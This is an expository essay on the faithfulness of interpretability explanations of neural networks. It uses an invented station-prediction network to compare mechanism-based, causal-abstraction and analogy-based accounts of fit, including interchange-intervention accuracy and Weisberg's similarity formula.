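# What fidelity means for interpretability claims about a neural network's internal representations

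## What an interpretability claim can be faithful to

Interpretability is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs are good enough. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the steps that the trained network carries out, and they almost never know what those steps are. Researchers look for those steps and report what they find in claims such as "this part of the network detects French text" or "these two components together copy a name from earlier in the sentence".

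An interpretability claim is a researcher's explanation of what goes on inside a network, and its fidelity is how well it fits what goes on there. Researchers usually call this faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a network's output. The thesis distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, because an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but still miss the computations that influenced the output. This definition can be hard to apply because an explanation nearly always fits its target (the thing it is about) in some respects but not others. There is also more than one possible target, because the states inside a network may themselves be about something, such as a city, a chess position or a railway line.

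### Activations, layers and network features

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its parameters and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. In the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the layers share one running list for each word or word fragment of the text. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, every layer takes this list as input and adds its own output to it, so the activations at any depth are the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A list of d numbers can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space defines a way to turn the list into a single number,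 by multiplying each entry by a fixed weight and adding the results.

Early researchers hoped to interpret a network one neuron (one number in the list) at a time. That mostly failed, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trace this finding through both artificial and biological networks in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One proposed reason is that networks represent more meanings than they have dimensions, so the meanings must share neurons. Researchers therefore turned to patterns spread over many neurons. A network feature is a pattern of this kind that they treat as one unit of meaning. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for a network feature: its activation should predict that the concept is present, and it should causally influence behaviour that involves the concept. In the most common version,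 each network feature is a direction, and the activations h are roughly a weighted sum of these directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where α₁ is how strongly the direction φ₁ is present for a given input. The survey treats this as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the pattern inside the network and sometimes for what the pattern is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. "Network feature" always means the vehicle. "Feature" alone has a wider sense, common in the philosophy of science, and means any property or relation that two things may or may not share, such as an order or a set of distances.

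### Four tools

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. A researcher can divide the network into parts and ask what each one does, or start from a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it.

Probes serve the second approach. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. The simplest probe computes Wh + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and converts the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property in an easily readable form. The network may not use that information, since activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing. A probe can also succeed because of its own flexibility, so Barez and colleagues want researchers to train the same probe on random labels as well and report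 how much better it does on the real ones.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a network apart without a list of concepts chosen in advance. It is a second, smaller network with two halves. The encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and the second is a charge for having many or large entries in z. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z goes with one direction in the original activations. To name that direction, researchers collect the inputs on which the entry is most active and look for what they have in common. An SAE is a stand-in for part of the network, so an accurate reconstruction leaves open whether the network itself works with the same units.

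A circuit is a portion of a network's wiring diagram that describes how parts work together. Its nodes are components or network features, and its edges are the routes by which information passes between them. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, a small two-layer transformer predicts C. A component in the first layer writes information about each token (a word or word fragment) into the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a component in the next layer uses this information to locate C and raises the odds of C as the next output.

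None of these three tools establishes by itself that the network relies on what the researcher has found. To test this, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In ablation, they remove information from the activations. To remove a direction w, they replace h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which sets the component along w to zero and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If performance drops, the network was probably relying on that information, though removal can damage neighbouring information too. If performance doesn't drop, the result is inconclusive, because another pathway may carry the same information. In patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

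### A network that predicts the next station

An invented example shows what these tools can and cannot settle. Four stations, A, B, C and D, lie on a railway line from west to east, with gaps of 1, 1 and 6 km. A network receives the name of a station and whether the trip is eastbound or westbound, and predicts the next station. It answers all six possible questions correctly, three eastbound and three westbound. One direction in its activations stores the stations in the right order but evenly spaced, with readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3. For eastbound trips, the network takes the current station's reading and outputs the station with the next higher one. For westbound trips, it uses a separate lookup table (D to C, C to B, B to A) instead of the readings.

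A researcher studies this network and claims that it "stores the order and uses it to predict the next station".

Good evidence supports the claim. A probe would find the order. If the researcher removed the direction, every reading would become 0, which is A's reading, so the network would answer B on every eastbound trip, which is right from A but wrong from B and C. If the researcher gave the network B's reading on an eastbound trip from A, it would answer C. The same interventions would not change its answers on westbound trips, but a researcher who tested only eastbound trips would find no problem with the claim.

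### Two relations that come apart

Fidelity to the network is how well an explanation fits what the network does internally, and fidelity to the world is how well a representation inside the network fits the things it is about. Either is possible without the other, as two other statements about the same network illustrate. "One direction stores the stations evenly spaced" is a true description of the network, but the even spacing misrepresents the railway, where C and D are six times as far apart as A and B. "The network uses its stored order on westbound trips" is a false description of the network, although the stored order matches the real order of the stations.

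Sharkey and colleagues give similar examples from real networks. Some image classifiers identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. That explanation correctly describes what the classifiers do, even though fingers are not part of a fish. In another example, a small transformer learned to do modular addition (the kind used on a clock face) with a Fourier transform, which breaks quantities into waves. Someone who assumed that it carried digits as people do would have described the network wrongly, even if its answers were correct.

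Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write the two relations as a chain, f ← h* ← g*, where f is the phenomenon under study, h* is a network trained to approximate it, and g* is an explanation of the network. They argue that even perfect predictions and a perfect explanation of the network do not justify concluding that the explanation also describes how the phenomenon works, though scientists who use networks for discovery often hope to draw that conclusion. The test of the first link compares the network's outputs with outcomes in the world, and the test of the second compares the explanation with the network, so neither test examines the structure of the phenomenon.

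The station network supports Oh and Jin's view. Its six correct answers are no evidence about distances, because a network with readings of 0, 1, 2 and 8 would give the same six answers. To learn that the last gap is 6 km, someone has to measure the track. Oh and Jin allow that reliable tracking is enough for a person who only wants predictions, and a passenger asking for the next stop is in that position. Their first link differs in emphasis from fidelity to the world. It concerns how well the network's predictions track the phenomenon, whereas fidelity to the world concerns the network's internal representations, which can be wrong even when all its answers are correct.

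Carrying information about the world is also not enough for an internal state to represent something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person reaches left for an object on the right, which suggests that the visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet the system's states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so a probe that recovers the position from them would score perfectly without revealing the error. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about what else a state needs to count as a representation.

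### Why a complete match is not the aim

Complete fidelity is easy to get, but it doesn't make an interpretation useful. A copy of a network matches it in every respect without helping a researcher understand it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, under its formal definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) made a similar point about artificial networks: scientists can know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history, and still have to ask what it would mean to understand how the network computes.

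An explanation has to leave things out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says an explanation should be faithful to the computation, legible to a human reader and broad enough to hold beyond the examples that suggested it, but warns that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. They add that nobody can measure how much a human-level description discards, because doing so would require the understanding of the network that the description is supposed to provide.

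When an explanation omits things on purpose, someone has to specify which features must match the network and how closely. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates two standards that are easy to confuse. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs, while explanatory faithfulness requires that the intermediate steps match as well. Suppose a second researcher explains the station network as one lookup table with six entries. The explanation is behaviourally faithful because its outputs match the network's on every trip, but its steps match only on westbound trips.

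Even under a single standard, established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two of these measures apply to explanations that pick out the words responsible for an output. Sufficiency is the drop in the network's score when only the chosen words remain, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are deleted, and a large drop is good. In an invented example, a network rates the review "superb, never overlong" as positive with a score of 0.9. The table gives invented scores for two one-word explanations of this rating.

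| Chosen word | Score with only that word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without that word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| never | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Superb" scores better on sufficiency and "never" scores better on comprehensiveness, though both measures are working correctly. Shanklin and colleagues see faithfulness as one shared requirement that is incompletely specified. It leaves open what an explanation asserts about the network, which comparisons bear on that assertion and how to combine the results. Whoever evaluates an explanation has to make those choices and justify them for the use at hand. Their analysis covers explanations of single outputs in terms of the input, not circuits or directions, but the researcher's claim about the stations raises the same problem. The network does represent the order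 of the stations and partly relies on it to predict. But the claim doesn't mention distances, so it is unclear whether the false spacing should count against it, and "uses it to predict" could mean on some trips or on all of them.

Five accounts of fidelity differ on what makes an explanation faithful to a network. On the mechanism account, an explanation is faithful when its parts and steps match those the network uses to produce its outputs. On the analogy account, researchers assess fidelity by identifying which features the explanation and the network share, which they do not share, and which nobody has checked yet. On the model-theoretic account, an explanation is faithful when it preserves structure, meaning that relations among its parts correspond, wholly or partly, to relations inside the network. On a perspectival account, the required fit depends on what the researcher means the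 parts of the explanation to stand for and on the explanation's purpose. On the inferential account, researchers judge an explanation by what conclusions about the network it lets them draw and whether those conclusions are true.

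## Fidelity as a match with the network's own mechanism

On the mechanism account, an explanation of a neural network is faithful to the extent that it describes the particular procedure the network learned in training. An explanation can match the network's outputs without doing this, because different procedures can give the same results. For example, one program sorts a list of names by swapping neighbours until nothing is out of place, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both produce the same sorted list, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting to explain why a simplified stand-in for part of a neural network can have the same effect as the original and still work differently.

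This is a form of scientific realism, the view that good theories describe things that exist whether or not anyone has a theory about them. Realism about networks has some advantages over realism about electrons, because researchers can read every activation exactly, repeat any experiment and change any number inside the network. If a network does contain a definite procedure, that procedure is easier to examine than most things scientists study.

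### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a detailed version of this account. They argue that a network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that those regularities leave structure inside it. They therefore reject the picture of a network as an oracle that gives predictions without reasons. Their "ur-explanation" (the German prefix "ur-" means "original") is the idealised explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure. It consists of computations over learned representations that lead from the input to the output. On this view, the explanation researchers are looking for already exists, independently of them.

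The ur-explanation does not have to be elegant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts. For the station network, the ur-explanation would be that the stored order produces the answers on eastbound trips and the lookup table produces them on westbound trips.

The distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness also comes from this work. Many published measures are behavioural. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a circuit's faithfulness as how well it replicates the full network's performance. An explanation can score well on such a measure and still get the mechanism wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network of true-or-false operations whose mechanism the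 researchers knew in advance. A cross-layer transcoder is a sparse replacement for a network's layers, in which one unit can contribute to several later layers at once. In the experiment, transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step routes, which matched the network's behaviour but hid the order of the network's steps.

Explanatory faithfulness is meant to exclude such cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as explanatorily faithful to a network, over a set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's actual activations. The stages of the explanation should therefore correspond to places in the network.

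This definition is stricter than a comparison of outputs, but it has two problems. First, it doesn't say how to compare sᵢ with xᵢ when they are different kinds of thing. An explanation of the station network might contain the statement "the position is 1", while the network holds a long list of numbers. Second, the definition is too easy to satisfy, because a complete record of the network's arithmetic on an input matches every activation perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation" and argue that it isn't a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Since the record matches the activations without mentioning any learned structure, matching the activations is a different requirement from matching the ur-explanation.

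### Does success show that there is only one?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique. They adapt the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. The argument is that scientific theories accurately predict new phenomena, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. The best theories are therefore probably approximately true, and the things they mention probably exist.

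They apply this argument twice, first with the network in place of the theory. The network predicts well on new data, so its internal representations probably correspond to things in the world. This step concerns fidelity to the world, and the station network's false spacing is a reason for caution. They then put the researcher's explanation in place of the theory. If it predicts the activations at each layer very well, and interventions confirm that these activations work as representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence for such explanations to routinely fail to match the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a successful explanation is probably approximately faithful, and that ur-explanations are well defined and unique.

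The argument gives some support to the first conclusion but not to uniqueness, because none of its premises compares two successful explanations. For example, under one description of the station network's eastbound procedure, the network outputs the station with the next higher reading. Under another, it adds 1 to the current reading and outputs the station whose reading equals the sum. Since the readings are 0, 1, 2 and 3, both descriptions predict every reading and every answer. They also agree whenever a researcher replaces one station's reading with another's. The two are equally successful, so the success of one can't show that the other is false.

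A realist can reasonably reply that there was a fact about the procedure all along, and that a better experiment reveals it. When the researcher sets the reading to 0.5, the network outputs B, the station with the next higher reading, whereas the second description leads to 1.5, where there is no station. But this reply relies on the experiment, and the no-miracles argument doesn't guarantee that a deciding experiment always exists.

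*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both appeared valid but described mutually inconsistent mechanisms. A realist will say that at least one explanation is wrong, but neither group's success shows which.

The argument also depends on how often wrong explanations pass the tests. Suppose that only 1 of 100 candidate explanations is right, that the right one always passes and that 5 per cent of the wrong ones pass too. About six candidates will pass, and each of those has about a 17 per cent chance of being right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an earlier formal version of the no-miracles argument left out such base rates, and they refer readers to one that includes them. They also concede that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak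 to establish explanatory faithfulness. To judge how strongly a pass supports an explanation, researchers would need to know how often wrong explanations pass, and they can measure that only where they already know the mechanism, as in the transcoder experiment.

### Causal abstraction

The first gap in the layer-by-layer definition is that it gives no way to compare an explanation with a network whose parts look nothing like it. Causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple algorithm correspond to interventions on the network, addresses this gap. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a formal version in four steps.

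1. The researcher writes the explanation as a causal model H, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The network L already has this form, with its activations as the variables.
2. The researcher chooses an alignment map τ, which translates the network's activations into values of H's variables.
3. A second map, ω, pairs each intervention i on the network with an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm.
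4. The researcher checks whether the two routes from an intervention to a result agree:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher makes the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and runs it. If the two sides are equal for every intervention that ω covers, the algorithm correctly predicts what the network would do under those interventions, as well as what it does without intervention.

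One of their examples shows why the alignment map is needed. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). A simple algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In a small hand-built network, two neurons receive the first pair, x₁ and x₂, and compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). These values are equal exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the alignment map translates equal values into "same" and unequal values into "different". Neither neuron carries this information alone, since the first one is 0 both when the inputs are equal and when x₂ is larger.

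In practice, researchers usually test the relation with interchange interventions, a form of patching. They copy the activations that the alignment map assigns to a variable from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the results. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests in which the outputs agree:

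IIA = (number of swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (number of swaps tested)

### Testing the claim about the stations

The researcher claimed that the network "stores the order and uses it to predict the next station". Written as an algorithm, the claim has a variable for the station's position (0, 1, 2 or 3) and a rule that outputs the station at the next higher position on eastbound trips and the next lower one on westbound trips. The alignment map converts the reading along the direction in the activations into the position.

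For an eastbound test, let the base be a trip from A and the source a trip from B. The researcher runs the network on the trip from B and records the reading, 1, then runs it on the trip from A but replaces that trip's reading, 0, with 1. The network outputs C, the station with the next higher reading. Setting the position to 1 in the algorithm on an eastbound trip also gives C, so the claim passes the test.

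In a westbound test, the base is a trip from D and the source is a trip from C. The researcher replaces D's reading, 3, with C's reading, 2. The network still outputs C, because its lookup table still has D as the current station. The algorithm outputs B for a westbound trip with the position set to 2, so the claim fails.

| Base trip | Reading copied from | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer | Agreement |
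|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, eastbound | B | C | C | yes |
| B, eastbound | C | D | D | yes |
| D, westbound | C | C | B | no |
| C, westbound | D | B | C | no |

Each direction has three possible trips, so there are six ways to choose a base and a different source in that direction. The claim passes all six eastbound tests and fails all six westbound ones, so its IIA is 6/12, or 50 per cent. Including swaps in which the base and source are the same trip, which the claim passes automatically, would raise the score to 12/18, or 67 per cent, without any change to the network or the claim.

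A score of 50 per cent doesn't show that the failures are all on westbound trips. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) criticises IIA for this and proposes searching for groups of inputs within which every swap agrees. On the station network, such a search would separate the eastbound trips from the westbound ones. The researcher could then claim, more accurately, that the stored order produces the eastbound answers and a table produces the westbound answers. This claim correctly predicts that swapping readings has no effect on westbound trips, so it passes all twelve tests.

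An explanation can get a perfect score and still be wrong about the intermediate steps. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), IIA uses only the algorithm's output and ignores its variables, mechanisms and causal graph. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) concludes that perfect IIA does not certify causal abstraction in general, since the intermediate variables may still be inconsistent with the network. Suppose the researcher adds a variable for the distance to the next station, and this variable never affects the answer. The explanation would still score 100 per cent on eastbound trips, although the network stores nothing that corresponds to the real distances.

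The usual definition of causal abstraction lets researchers leave some activations out of an explanation, so they should also change those activations and confirm that the behavior being explained stays the same. If an explanation covers only eastbound trips, they should alter the lookup table and check that the eastbound answers don't change.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to define when a system implements an algorithm. Under their definition, a network implements an algorithm if two operations, applied in order, turn a causal model of the network into the algorithm. The first translates the network's numbers into a new description without losing any information, as rotating the axes of a graph does. The second groups the translated numbers into larger variables and ignores some distinctions among those numbers.

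The translation is usually necessary for trained networks. Researchers looked for the same-or-different algorithm in networks trained on that task and could not find it when they treated groups of neurons as its variables, but they found it after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. This is encouraging evidence for a realist, because psychologists had proposed the algorithm as a hypothesis about people and animals, and the researchers found its causal structure in a network that nobody had designed to contain it.

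The difficulty is deciding which translations to allow. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, every network implements every algorithm that solves its task if translations are unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation of their definition. They accept a minimal notion of implementation that provides control in principle, and add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. To explain behaviour, the algorithm should also help to predict what the system does in new cases. For example, a child who uses the simple algorithm to solve the same-or-different task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows. A translation is more likely to support such predictions if the parts it picks out belong to the system's own mechanism.

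A realist could try to define the right mechanism by admitting only native translations, but Geiger and colleagues expect the suitable restrictions to differ between kinds of system and between tasks, and they tie the choice to the explanation's purpose. Their theory gives realists a precise test for a proposed mechanism, but it doesn't commit anyone to a single correct mechanism.

The theory also bears on what it means for part of a network to represent a property. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The station network's direction meets all three on eastbound trips. If the direction holds B's reading during a trip from A, it misrepresents where the train is, and the network gives the wrong answer. On westbound trips, the direction still carries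 the information, but the network doesn't use it.

The third condition is hard to reconcile with the idea that the closest match is always best. Imagine a network that follows the same-or-different algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents this pair. But a second algorithm, with the exception written into its rules, matches the network perfectly, and under those rules the network has made no mistake. To describe the case as an error, researchers have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits the network less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest possible reasons for this preference, such as better predictions or a tendency in the larger system to correct the answer, but neither reason is that the simpler algorithm matches the network's current mechanism more closely.

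### Explanations built from parts

Ayonrinde later co-wrote *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, which revises the layer-by-layer definition. Layers may be the wrong units, because engineers can often implement the same computation with more or fewer layers, and some circuits span several layers. The revised account instead divides a network into components that researchers can describe separately and put back together.

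It distinguishes a network's syntax (its components and how they connect) from its semantics (the functions those components compute). A valid explanation describes each component both from its place in the structure (I_S) and from its behaviour (I_C), and the two descriptions must agree: I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧, where ⟦·⟧ maps each component to the function it computes. This condition rules out labels that nobody has checked against what a component does, and accounts of behaviour with no connection to the network's parts.

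Agreement alone is a weak requirement, since "a mathematical function" is a true description of any component. The account therefore adds compositional faithfulness: a description must contain enough detail to rebuild the component. If R is the procedure for rebuilding a component from its description, then for every component f

d(⟦f⟧, R(I_S(f))) ≤ ε

where d measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt function and ε is the largest difference the researcher will accept. "Handles eastbound trips" is a true description of part of the station network, but nobody could rebuild that part from it. "Outputs the station with the next higher reading" is enough for someone who knows the readings. Among explanations that stay within the tolerance, the account prefers the shortest, which disposes of the complete record of the network's arithmetic.

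If the tolerance is zero, rebuilding every component also recovers the whole network's behaviour. If it is larger, small errors in successive components may add up, so researchers would still have to test the rebuilt network. The account is also less purely realist than the one it revises, because the researcher chooses the tolerance, the measure d and the data on which to apply it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* accepts that these choices make faithfulness relative.

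### Partial fit as error

In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) credits them with the idea and shows how several existing measures, including IIA, can express that degree. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, likewise describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness.

A realist can interpret these degrees as distances from one right answer, the ur-explanation. Every other explanation is wrong by some amount. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects this to IIA, where a score of 100 per cent means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score gives the degree to which it does so approximately. Because a perfect score can still hide errors, treating IIA as an estimate of the distance is safer. Nobody can measure the distance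 directly because, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, the true reasoning process of a complex system is typically unknown.

A single distance doesn't show which parts of a network's behaviour an explanation gets wrong. In the station network, the second researcher's six-entry lookup table gives the stored readings no role, so it implies that swapping them never changes an answer. That is true in all six westbound tests but false in all six eastbound ones, so the table scores 50 per cent. The researcher's original claim gets the same score, but it is wrong about the westbound tests instead.

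Which claim is closer to the truth depends on how much each trip counts, and the query-distribution framework makes that choice explicit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers always interpret a network at a chosen level of precision and by a chosen measure, and that these choices depend on how they want to use the explanation. A realist can accept all of this and still hold that there is one right answer. Someone who cares only about eastbound trips has good reason to prefer the original claim, but that preference doesn't make the network use its stored order on the way back.

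## Fidelity as shared features: the analogy account

On the analogy account, researchers start with the parts of an explanation rather than a single score such as IIA. They list features that the explanation and the network might share, check which ones both have, and only then judge the overall fit.

The analogy account comes from the philosophy of scientific models. There, a model is usually something scientists build or write down, such as a scale model or a set of equations, and its target is a part of the world. When we apply the account to interpretability, the explanation is the model and the network is the target.

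### Positive, negative and neutral analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out the central distinction in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her best-known example is the billiard-ball model of gases, in which physicists picture a gas as many small hard balls that move at random and bounce off one another and the walls of their container. The balls and the gas molecules share some features, such as motion and impact, which Hesse calls the positive analogy. Other features, such as being red or white, belong only to the balls, and she calls these the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the balls that nobody has yet been able to put in either group.

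Hesse thought that a model is useful for research because of its neutral analogy. Physicists already know about the positive analogy and have set the negative analogy aside, so new predictions have to come from the features still in doubt. For example, James Clerk Maxwell worked out in 1860 that if a gas behaves like colliding balls, its viscosity (its resistance to flow) should not depend on its density. This surprised him, but his later experiments confirmed it.

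Hesse presented the argument as a debate between two imaginary scientists. One follows the physicist Pierre Duhem and regards models as aids to thought that scientists can discard once they have the equations. The other follows the physicist Norman Campbell and replies that a model with a neutral analogy gives scientists a reason to extend a theory to new phenomena in one way rather than another, which equations alone do not.

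Not every neutral feature is a good bet. Hesse thought that scientists have grounds to expect one in the target if, in the model, it has a causal connection with features that they already know the target shares, and if they have found no essential difference between the two. The claim that the station network "stores the order and uses it to predict the next station" met this standard before anyone ran the westbound tests. The researcher knew that the network stored the order and used it on eastbound trips, so it was reasonable to expect the same on westbound trips. The expectation was wrong, but it was still useful, because it told the researcher which experiment to run. The westbound swaps then moved the feature from the neutral analogy to the negative one. (Partial structures, which belong to the model-theoretic account, are a formal version of Hesse's three groups.)

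### Respects and degrees

Nearly every model has some positive and some negative analogy, so scientists also need a way to state how good the fit should be. In 1988 the philosopher Ronald Giere proposed that scientists who use a model hypothesize that a particular real system is similar to the model in certain respects and to certain degrees. His reason, quoted in *Holistic Modeling* (Fang, 2017), was that anything is similar to anything else in some respect and to some degree, so a claim of similarity is empty until someone specifies the relevant respects and degrees.

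Giere later added scientists and their purposes to his account. Toon (2012), in *Similarity and Scientific Representation*, explains why a similarity theory needs them. Crick and Watson's original model of DNA may be very similar to the reconstruction of it in the Science Museum, but it represents the DNA molecule, not the reconstruction. Similarity is also symmetric, whereas representation normally isn't. If an explanation is similar to a network, the network is equally similar to the explanation, but it doesn't represent the explanation.

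These points count against similarity as a theory of what makes one thing represent another, but much less against similarity as a theory of fidelity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) argues that in Giere's later version, scientists' intentions establish that the model represents the target, and similarity serves only as a standard of accuracy or a way to classify models. An interpretability researcher needs only the standard of accuracy, because everyone already agrees which network the explanation is about.

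### Weisberg's formula

Giere said little about how to choose the respects or measure the degrees. The philosopher Michael Weisberg filled this gap with weighted feature matching, an account he adapted from Tversky's work in psychology. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Tversky argued against the usual treatment of similarity as closeness between points in a space. Distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky instead described each object as a set of features. In his theory, shared features raise the similarity of two objects, and features that only one of them has lower it.

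Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, replaced Tversky's two objects with a model and a target, and divided their features into attributes, which are states and patterns, and mechanisms, which are the rules that produce them. He illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, in which two groups of agents live on a chessboard. Each agent wants at least 30 per cent of its neighbours to belong to its own group, and moves to the nearest empty square if fewer do. The agents end up in segregated clusters, although none of them strongly prefers segregation. The clusters are attributes, while the preference and the rule for moving are mechanisms. Philadelphia, as the target, has clusters too, but its streets don't form a perfectly regular grid, and its residents almost certainly don't all share one simple preference.

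Weisberg (2015), in *Biology and Philosophy symposium on Simulation and Similarity*, gives the full formula for the similarity of a model m to a target t:

S(m, t) = [θf(Mₐ∩Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ∩Tₘ)] / [θf(Mₐ∩Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ∩Tₘ) + αf(Mₐ−Tₐ) + βf(Mₘ−Tₘ) + γf(Tₐ−Mₐ) + δf(Tₘ−Mₘ)]

M and T are the features of the model and of the target, and the subscripts a and m stand for attributes and mechanisms. Mₐ∩Tₐ is the set of attributes that both have, Mₐ−Tₐ the set that only the model has, and Tₐ−Mₐ the set that only the target has. The function f gives the total weight of a set of features, so a modeller can make some features count more than others. The Greek letters are weights for whole terms, which let the modeller decide, for example, that missing mechanisms matter less than missing attributes. The result lies between 0, when model and target share nothing on the list, and 1, when they share everything that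 counts.

### The construal

Someone has to choose the list of features and the weights. In Weisberg's account these choices depend on the modeller's construal, which he describes in his book *Simulation and Similarity* (2013). A construal is a modeller's statement of what the parts of a model stand for, what it covers and how close a fit is required. It has four parts, which are easy to write out for the stations:

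- The assignment pairs parts of the model with parts of the target. In the researcher's algorithm, the position variable stands for the reading along one direction in the network's activations.
- The intended scope is the set of aspects of the target that the modeller wants to capture. The researcher might choose all trips, or only eastbound ones.
- Dynamical fidelity criteria set how close the model's output must come to the target's. The researcher might require the same answer on every trip within the scope.
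- Representational fidelity criteria set how closely the model's internal structure must match the causal structure of the target. The researcher might require the algorithm to predict the result of every swap of readings.

The assignment works much like an alignment map. The two kinds of fidelity criteria resemble behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, except that a modeller uses them to set in advance how close the match must be. Researchers have to make these choices before they can calculate a score, though whether interpretability papers should publish a construal is a separate question.

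### Scoring the claim about the stations

The table lists five features that bear on the researcher's claim about the station network, with invented weights.

| Feature | Kind | In the explanation | In the network | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the order of the stations | attribute | yes | yes | 3 |
| Stores it along one direction | attribute | yes | yes | 2 |
| Uses the stored order for eastbound predictions | mechanism | yes | yes | 3 |
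| Uses the stored order for westbound predictions | mechanism | yes | no | 3 |
| Uses a lookup table for westbound predictions | mechanism | no | yes | 3 |

Suppose that all six Greek letters equal 1. The shared features have a total weight of 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. The explanation has one extra feature with a weight of 3, and it misses one with a weight of 3, so

S = 8 / (8 + 3 + 3) = 8/14 ≈ 0.57

If the researcher limits the scope to eastbound trips, the last two rows drop out and the score becomes 8/8, or 1. The network and the researcher's claims about eastbound trips stay the same, so a score means very little to a reader who doesn't know the scope.

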